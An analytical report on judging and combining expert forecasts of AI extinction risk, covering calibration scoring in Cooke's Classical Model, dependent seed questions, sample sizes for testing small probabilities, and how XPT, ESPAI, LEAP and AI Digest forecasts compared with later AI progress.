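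Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2011) proposed weighting experts by how close their central values are to the truth, as an alternative to Cooke's method. They compared the two methods with equal weights and individual experts on five data sets. No method was likely to be consistently better than another, but Cooke's was generally the most suitable for judging uncertainty, and theirs was preferable for central values. This favors Cooke's method for studying extinction, where the unlikely end of the range matters most, but five data sets can't settle the question.

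Some experts are clearly better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If differences in score were due to luck, the scores in the shuffled panels would have resembled those in the real ones. They didn't, and the probability of luck producing the real panels' results was about one in a million or less.

### Gaming the calibration score

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. It doesn't always, as expert C's record shows. C's ranges were slightly too wide, so no true answer fell outside them, and C's calibration score was 0.24. If C had dishonestly given an absurdly low range on one question and an absurdly high one on another, the counts would have been 1, 9, 9 and 1, and the score would have been a perfect 1.

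Cooke replied that rewarding each answer and producing a calibrated combination of experts' answers are different aims, and illustrated this with two invented weather forecasters. Over 1,000 days, each forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. Under a quadratic score, one of the proper scoring rules, the second forecaster scores higher (0.835 against 0.665) despite being badly calibrated.

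Anyone who had seen the second forecaster's record could read "55%" as certain rain and would find that forecaster far more useful. But a reader who has to take a number at face value, as with a 5% chance of extinction, needs it to be well calibrated. Analysts should check calibration in that case, and also watch for experts who manipulate the count.

### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seeds are independent, but analysts often choose seeds that aren't, such as the same statistic for several regions. One study of political violence had 21 seeds, eight of which were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. A worldwide surge in violence would push all eight true answers into the top interval for every expert, making even a calibrated expert look badly calibrated because of one surprise.

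Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measures how much dependence among seed questions distorts calibration scores and proposes a correction. In simulations with 100 closely related seeds, the usual score fell below 0.05 for as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected rate of about 5%. Adding more seeds from the same source made the problem worse, because the number of seeds grew much faster than the independent information they provided.

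The simplest correction divides T by a design effect, which measures how much dependence between the seed questions increases the variation in the counts. With a design effect of 2, twenty seed questions give as much information as ten independent ones. For the invented experts, this halves T and changes the scores as follows.

| Expert | Score if the seeds are independent | Score with a design effect of 2 | Weight before, no cut-off | Weight after, no cut-off |
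|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.93 | 91% | 78% |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.017 | Below 0.1% | 6% |
| C | 0.24 | 0.55 | 9% | 16% |

B still looks overconfident, but the evidence for this is more than a hundred times weaker. Across 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts score below 0.05 by the usual method. Calleo finds that this share would be 52.5% if the design effect were 2. In three studies with 18 to 21 seeds, the main estimates of the effective number of seeds are 11 to 13.

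In Calleo's simulations, however, weights from corrected scores performed about as well on new questions as the usual weights, or slightly worse, because the experts whose usual scores were too low were mostly poor judges anyway. The correction is more useful for deciding whether a particular expert is miscalibrated than for improving the combined forecast.

Seed questions about AI are likely to be strongly dependent on one another. A better training method can sharply raise scores on tests of mathematics, coding and science all at once, so twenty questions about next year's benchmarks may provide little more information than one question about the pace of progress. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them provides less information than 15 independent seeds.

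The data can't fully resolve this, because all the experts face the same outcomes. If a whole panel underestimates AI progress on 20 questions in one year, its members may share a habit of underestimating, which would make their long-range forecasts suspect too. Or their forecasts may have been reasonable, and one surprise affected many of the questions. Only results from several years, preferably with different kinds of surprise, could distinguish these explanations.

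### What a seed question for extinction would look like

Good seed questions require the same kind of judgement as the target question. For AI extinction, they would be about yes-or-no events that seem very unlikely, involve AI, arise in ways nobody has seen before and resolve within a few years. No available set of questions has all these features.

| Possible seeds | What they test | What they miss |
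|---|---|---|
| Next year's AI benchmark scores | Knowledge of AI progress | Rare events; independence |
| Rare harms from AI within a year | Judgement of small AI risks | Large numbers of questions; global scale |
| Obscure rare events in past records, such as whether a named airline had a fatal crash in a given year | Calibration at low probabilities | Knowledge of AI; events without precedent |

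The second row comes closest. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a "harm event" by 2050, which is about 4% a year if the rate is constant. Organisers could get more questions by asking about smaller harms, or about particular countries and industries, but one faulty system in wide use could cause many of these harms at once.

Questions of the kind in the third row can be written in large numbers. The answer to a seed question only has to be unknown to the expert, so an analyst with good records could write hundreds about past events in an afternoon. They would show whether about 1% of the things a person gives a 1% chance turn out to be true when past frequencies can guide the estimate, but no such frequencies exist for extinction.

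Part of the Classical Model still works for yes-or-no seeds, with two outcomes instead of four intervals and one degree of freedom for T. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 20 independent events. The calibration score is 0.53 if none happens and 0.20 if one does, and neither score is low enough to signal poor calibration. Yet a forecaster whose "1%" events happen 5% of the time would get one of these two results 74% of the time. Twenty seeds can therefore be enough to detect overconfidence about quantities, but they are almost no help in detecting an expert who understates small risks fivefold.

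### How many questions a small probability needs

With 110 independent questions, the test begins to be useful. A rule that flags a forecaster when four or more of their "1%" events happen would wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster 2.5% of the time. It would have an 81% chance of catching a forecaster whose "1%" events happen 5% of the time. The table gives the approximate number of independent, resolved questions needed for an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated forecaster, with at most a 5% chance of flagging a calibrated one.

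| Forecaster says | Events really happen | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% of the time | 35 |
| 1% | 5% | 110 |
| 1% | 2% | 900 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 1.1 million |

The number of questions needed to detect a fivefold error is roughly 1.1 divided by the stated probability, because the test depends on a few events happening. The last row uses the XPT superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI by 2030, which is too low to test with any practical number of questions.

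Surveying more experts doesn't help, because 1,500 forecasts from 300 people about the same five events can still be checked against only five outcomes. The XPT's 38 resolved questions would have been too few even if they had all been about independent 1% events.

Even more questions are needed if their outcomes are correlated. If questions come in groups of 20 that share a cause, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so about 320 questions are needed instead of 110. A monthly survey like LEAP that added five independent "1%" questions to each round would take 22 months to ask 110 of them, and would then have to wait for the last ones to resolve. With "0.1%" questions, asking enough would take 18 years.

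Comparing two groups that disagree strongly is easier than measuring one group's calibration precisely. Suppose the XPT's AI specialists gave each of 100 independent events a 3% chance and its superforecasters gave each 0.38%, a disagreement as large as theirs about extinction, and the outcomes would soon be known. If two or more of the events happened, the specialists' figures would look better, and otherwise the superforecasters' would. This rule would pick the wrong group about 6% of the time if the superforecasters' figures were right and about 19% of the time if the specialists' were. A hundred well-chosen questions could therefore provide good evidence about which group judges small AI risks better, though they wouldn't show which is right about extinction.

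Weights based on rare events are unstable even with that many questions. Suppose one expert gives 3% to each of 100 independent events, and another gives 0.1%. Their calibration scores depend heavily on whether none, one or two of the events happen:

| Events that happen, out of 100 | Score of the expert who said 3% | Score of the expert who said 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
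| 2 | 0.53 | 0.004 |

With no events, the less worried expert gets nearly 50 times the weight of the other, and the information score then widens the gap. With two events, the more worried expert gets more than 100 times the weight. After a few years without events, performance weighting would therefore give almost all the weight to whoever gave the lowest estimates. That is fair only if the lack of events is also evidence about the risk of extinction. People who expect the danger to arrive with much more capable systems would say that it mostly isn't.

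The choice of weights has a large effect on the combined probability because a weighted average can't fall below any expert's estimate multiplied by that expert's weight. If nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%, equal weights give 2.1%. Excluding the tenth expert gives 0.1%, a twentyfold drop that could depend on one or two seed questions.

Analysts can get round the shortage of rare events by breaking extinction into steps with moderate probabilities, as Carlsmith did. His argument has six steps, and the probabilities of the four behind the 14% estimate ranged from 40% to 80%. At that level, a few dozen questions are enough to expose a large error. The analyst could ask seed questions about the steps, such as whether companies deploy systems that their own safety teams have advised against. But small errors multiply, so if an expert overstates the probability of each of four steps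 by a factor of 1.2, which would be hard to detect, the product is too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. The last steps, where powerful systems seek control and succeed, would still have no seed questions.

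## Checking forecasters of AI risk against what has already happened

Nobody can write seed questions for the last steps to extinction, but many people who estimated its probability also made shorter-term forecasts that events have since tested. The largest collection comes from the XPT. Outcomes were known for 38 of its 172 questions by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the forecasts on those 38. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants stopped revising their answers on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

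### Accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

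Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule gives extinction a probability of zero every year, so its forecasts of extinction will be perfectly accurate until extinction happens. Accuracy over three fairly quiet years is therefore not enough to show that someone is a good guide to catastrophe, since this rule did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

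The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. The median risk estimate of a varied group is therefore usually preferable to one prominent person's estimate, whichever kind of expert the group contains.

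Taking the median forecast removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose five forecasters predict scores of 20%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark, and the actual score is 50%. They miss by 21 points on average, but their median misses by five. If they had all guessed too low, at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, the median would miss by 30 points, slightly more than the average miss of 28.

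The XPT's participants shared some large errors of this kind. They overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

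| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

### How far the AI results favour the experts

Each ratio in the table measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups would then be 98% sure that the experts were the better guide.

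The outcomes were not independent, for the same reason that makes AI benchmarks poor seed questions in bulk: all four depended heavily on how fast AI improved. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress could be either fast or slow, and that each of the four outcomes had a 90% chance if it was fast and a 3% chance if it was slow. A forecaster who thought fast progress 25% likely would give each outcome about 25%, which is the experts' average across the four questions. One who thought it 8% likely would give each about 10%, the superforecasters' average. The probabilities of all four happening together are then

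0.25 × 0.9⁴ = 16% and 0.08 × 0.9⁴ = 5%,

since the slow case adds almost nothing. The ratio is about 3 to 1, not 65 to 1. With other assumptions about how closely the outcomes are tied to the pace of AI, it would be somewhat higher or lower, but 2 to 4 to 1 is a sensible range, and it is also the range of the four ratios taken singly.

Even 3 to 1 may overstate the experts' advantage in judgement. They expected more change than the superforecasters did both in AI, where it happened, and in hydrogen and carbon capture, where it mostly didn't. Some of their lead on AI could therefore come from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress. Other contests have produced the opposite ranking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a series run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2023 and AI experts underestimated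 it by more.

The choice between 65 and 3 still visibly changes a combined risk estimate. Weighting the two groups' medians for extinction from AI by 2100 equally gives 1.7%. Weighting them 3 to 1 in the experts' favour gives 2.3%, and 65 to 1 gives 3.0%, which leaves the superforecasters almost no influence. But neither the 3 to 1 nor the 65 to 1 weighting is suitable for a risk estimate, because the four questions test beliefs about how fast AI improves, and how fast someone expects progress to be doesn't determine how dangerous they think it is.

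### The mathematics milestones in ESPAI

Events have already severely tested two of the 39 task forecasts in the 2023 ESPAI. About 250 respondents per task estimated when it would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI an even chance within 22 years, by about 2045, of being able to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, including thinking up the theorems. It gave AI an even chance within 27 years, by about 2050, of being able to solve a problem from a list of long-standing ones "without more input from humans". The question's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

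On September 8, 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that an internal system proved that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and includes a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model on all six problems that were still open on September 1, and eventually ran as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours.

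That procedure matches the survey's wording unusually well, since the model received a list and solved one item. It is less clear that the result fits the phrase about human input. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its public release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The survey question doesn't restrict what a model may have learned beforehand, so the milestone still seems to have arrived, in roughly a ninth of the time given by the combined forecast.

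On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge worked with Claude, so this result fits the "without more input" wording less well. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

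The milestone about publishable theorems is nearly as far ahead of schedule. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which should count as "routinely" by any standard. The milestone also requires AI to generate the theorems, and whether it does is more debatable, because its best-known results answered questions that people had already posed.

The form of the question doesn't explain these misses. If asking for years rather than probabilities brought the mathematics milestones forward as much as it did high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents asked for years would still have expected a Millennium problem to be solved in about 19 years, which is far too late.

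However, one such event doesn't prove poor calibration. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within the first three, and events that calibrated forecasters give a 7% chance do sometimes happen. An analyst who, in late 2026, picks the two mathematics milestones is also using hindsight, since AI companies have put great effort into mathematics. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including wiring a new house, which the same respondents expected AI to be able to do in 17 years.

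The miss looks more serious next to forecasts made at other times:

| Forecast made | By whom | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest | Best score on MATH by June 2022: 12.7% | About 50% |
| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | Gold in July 2025 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI respondents | Even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium ones by 2050 | September 2026 |
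| 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% chance that AI solves, or helps substantially to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | METR's measure of task length at 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling by the end of the year | November 2026 |

The 60% comes from Murphy and colleagues, and the final forecast from Williams. The LEAP figure of 3.4 hours, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, refers to software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20 and rose by most of the expected amount in 18 days. Not every row is strictly a miss, because an expert who gave 60% by 2040 had said that the event would probably happen.

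The forecasts overlap in subject and partly in time, so they provide much less evidence than six separate surprises would. But the errors are in the same direction across five years and several groups of people, so a shared habit of underestimating AI progress explains them better than one unlucky year does.

### A survey that forecast the benchmarks well

At least one group has avoided this habit on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year, in a survey run by the website AI Digest and analysed by the research institute Epoch AI. The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Respondents were also unusually worried, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that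 HLMI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
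| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high.

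Respondents predicted AI's wider effects less accurately than its benchmark scores. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. Many of them would have tripled the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, but that gives $19.2 billion, which is still well short. They also expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

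Three questions were more about danger than speed. OpenAI rated its own models for several kinds of risk, and respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three rose. If the three were independent, the respondents' figures would imply only a 12% chance of that, so even this worried group was, if anything, not worried enough. The evidence is thin because the company rated its own products, and the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not harm that anybody has suffered.

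The survey also allows a rough check on calibration. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained the answer, with a low of 58% for revenue and a high of 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. The average is close to the ideal of 80%, but it rests on only seven outcomes.

### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust on risk

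If accurate forecasters tended to give lower or higher estimates of extinction risk than others, a reader could give their estimates more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a pattern in the XPT by sorting participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and comparing each quarter's estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

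Epoch AI's results are similar. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that a person can forecast benchmarks well and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they think benchmarks are weak evidence of whether machines can do real jobs. How strong that evidence is accounts for a large part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

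The near-zero correlations in the XPT have several possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates, because accuracy on them is partly luck. If the true correlation is 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in scores comes from skill, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero. More resolved questions would solve this problem.

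Combining questions on different subjects could also hide a real pattern. A participant who expected all technology to move fast would have gained on the AI questions and lost on the ones about hydrogen and carbon capture, and so had an ordinary total. Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this but could mislead in another way. People who expect fast AI progress also tend to expect AI to be dangerous, and AI did move fast, so the worried participants would probably look more accurate. Their scores would show that they were right about speed, but could be mistaken for evidence that they were right about danger.

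Another possibility is that the participants were too alike in skill. If everyone in a group is skilled, small differences in skill can't predict much, just as height doesn't predict much about which professional basketball players score most. If the correlation among people in general were 0.4, and skill varied only a third as much among participants, the correlation within the tournament would be about 0.14. The public sample makes this explanation less convincing. Members of the public were far less accurate than the superforecasters or the specialists, but the college graduates' median for extinction from AI falls between those two groups' medians, so a wider range of skill doesn't produce an obvious ordering either.

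Accuracy on short-run questions may also be unrelated to accuracy about long-run AI risk. Someone who can predict how quickly a benchmark score will climb may be no better than others at judging whether people could keep control of a system that outperforms them. The XPT can't separate this explanation from the others. For now, the short-run records give readers no good reason to adopt either group's risk estimate, or to dismiss a high estimate on the grounds that the person who gave it is a poor forecaster.

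### Correcting an estimate for the pace of AI

The resolved questions can still improve a risk estimate if a reader splits it into the chance that very advanced AI arrives by some date and the chance of extinction if it does, then uses the questions only on the part they test.

The XPT's follow-up survey allows a rough version of this. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. If extinction risk came only from futures with AGI by 2070, those figures would imply that superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of about 22%, and experts about 33%. (Medians don't strictly combine this way, but the approximation is good enough here.)

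The table multiplies different chances of AGI by 2070 by different levels of danger.

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Danger 1% (superforecasters) | Danger 3.5% (midpoint) | Danger 6% (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%: both groups' 2022 views, weighted equally | 0.28% | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| 31%: the same, weighted 3 to 1 for experts | 0.31% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 60%: LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 | 0.60% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
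| 90%: a reader persuaded by the results of 2026 | 0.90% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The 60% is the product of two median answers from LEAP, an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 75% chance that this happens by 2065. LEAP's definition of AGI is not identical to the XPT follow-up's, so the match is only approximate.

Giving the experts more weight for their better record on AI hardly changes the result, since the rows for 28% and 31% are almost the same. The two groups' views on timing were fairly close in 2022, and both now look too slow. Moving from their 2022 views to 90% roughly triples the risk in every column. The evidence on pace can't raise the risk further in this calculation, and superforecasters who accept all of it still end up below 1%. The sixfold difference between the columns remains, and no resolved question has tested it.

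The correction is even harder to apply to ESPAI's 5% figure. That question assumes HLMI and sets no deadline, so learning that HLMI will arrive sooner brings the risk forward but does not by itself change its probability. Respondents might still raise their figures if, like LEAP's experts, they think rapid progress is more dangerous.

Some of this correction has already happened. LEAP asked its panelists in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. If expecting slow AI progress were the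 main reason superforecasters gave low extinction estimates in 2022, the XPT's superforecasters should give much higher ones today. Asking them the original question again would be an easy way to test this.

People disagree about whether a result in mathematics is evidence of danger. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but adds that the ability to prove it might not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Suppose two people each thought it 5% likely, before the proof, that dangerously capable AI would arrive within a few years. One believes a proof by late 2026 was ten times as likely if such AI was coming as if it wasn't, and should now say 34%. The other believes the proof was equally likely either way, and should still say 5%. They agree on what happened, and the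 record so far can't show which of them has the right ratio.

### What the questions resolving in 2030 could add

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Even a "yes" would not multiply the 3 to 1 from the earlier questions by nine, because the answers to all of them depend on how fast AI advances.

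Other questions concern the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work. These are more promising because they test whether capabilities turn into large effects on the world, a step closer to catastrophe and one that people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that capabilities grow faster than their effects. AI revenue in 2025 grew faster than even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected, but the results of surveys of companies and workers may change more slowly.

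On many of the XPT's short-run questions, the experts and superforecasters agreed, so the outcomes can't show which group is more accurate. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Both also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 close to zero, so going without one by then won't help tell them apart either.

The 2030 results will also reflect participants' opinions from 2022, because their forecasts have been frozen since then. Many have presumably changed their minds about AI. A strong correlation between accuracy in 2030 and risk estimates would show whose 2022 views to trust, but it would be informative about current views only to the extent that people's judgement stays the same when their opinions change.

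The most useful questions would target the point on which optimists and pessimists disagree. Some LEAP optimists hope that smaller disasters will prompt protective rules. A survey could test this by asking whether a major government will pass binding limits on the systems involved within a year of the first AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people. Optimists should give a higher probability than pessimists, and the answer would be evidence about the danger of AI rather than the speed of its progress. But the question cannot be settled until such a disaster happens, and the median LEAP expert's forecast for "harm events" implies a chance of about 4% a year, or only about 15% by the end of 2030.
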